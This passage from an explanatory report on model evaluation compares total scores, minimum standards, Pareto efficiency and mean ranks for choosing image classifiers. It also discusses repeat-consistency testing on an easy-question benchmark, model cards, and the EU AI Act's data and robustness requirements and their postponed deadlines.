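A buyer could instead set a minimum standard for each dimension. If the buyer requires a calibration error of at most 0.005 and a relative accuracy under attack of at least 0.25, only ConvNeXtV2-B and EfficientNet-B6 qualify among the five models with the best QUBA scores. The two Hiera models fail on calibration, and the top-ranked model fails because its relative accuracy under attack is 0.21. Minimum standards are easy to explain and prevent a strong result on one dimension from making up for a weak one on another. However, someone has to justify the cut-offs, and a model that narrowly misses one is excluded no matter how well it does on the rest. Minimum standards also don't rank the models that pass.

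Another option is to publish the results without a total score. The buyer can then use Pareto efficiency to narrow the list, which needs no weights. But with nine dimensions, this removes few models. None of the five leaders beats another on all nine.

Mean ranks are simple to calculate, but the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B, and B is more robust than A. Each has one first place and one second, so they tie. If a new model ranks between them on robustness and last on accuracy, A drops to third on robustness and B takes the lead. If the new model instead ranks between them on accuracy and last on robustness, A takes the lead. A difference of 0.1 points can also affect the ranks as much as one of 10 points. QUBA avoids both problems because its means and standard deviations stay fixed.

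Setting minimum requirements on the dimensions that could cause harm, then comparing the other dimensions in a table, seems safer for choosing a model than using any total score. A total score is more useful for a first look through hundreds of models.

### Consistency across repeats and variants

Averaging over repeated attempts can hide failures, just as averaging over dimensions can. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models, most of which also accept images, on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

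The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Each family of questions had four variants, and models tried each variant four times. To get credit for a family, a model had to be right consistently across all the variants and tries. By that standard, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on every answer, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only about 61% of the time. The models did better than that, so their errors must cluster in particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

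Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so 85.8% probably understates reliability on easy questions in general. An ordinary image classifier gives the same label every time it sees the same file, so repeating the test on that file adds no information. Testing close variants does, because the label can change between nearly identical frames, as it did in ImageNet-P. A tester could apply the stricter rule to any classifier by giving credit for an object only if the model recognises it in each of several photographs.

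### Model cards and the EU AI Act

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as a standard way to publish results like these. A model card is a short document that states what a model is for, which data its developers used, and how it performs under different conditions and for different groups, including combinations such as older women. One of their example cards, for a classifier that detects smiles, lists four error rates by age and sex. The classifier's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Model cards have no total score. Their main weakness is that developers usually choose the tests and groups themselves.

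The European Union's AI Act requires some testing and disclosure for "high-risk" systems. This category includes police face searches but excludes one-to-one checks that only confirm a claimed identity.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, with suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on. The data must also reflect the place and setting of use. Developers must look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them.

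Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Their instructions must state their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The systems must cope with errors and faults, and developers must protect them against attacks, including inputs designed to make them fail. Neither article names a fairness criterion, a benchmark or a minimum score, so a developer whose system passes a test for one kind of robustness could still have to argue that its level of robustness is appropriate for the intended use.

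These duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include biometrics and law enforcement. The data governance requirements did not change. Other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline also shows the act taking full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment only delayed them.
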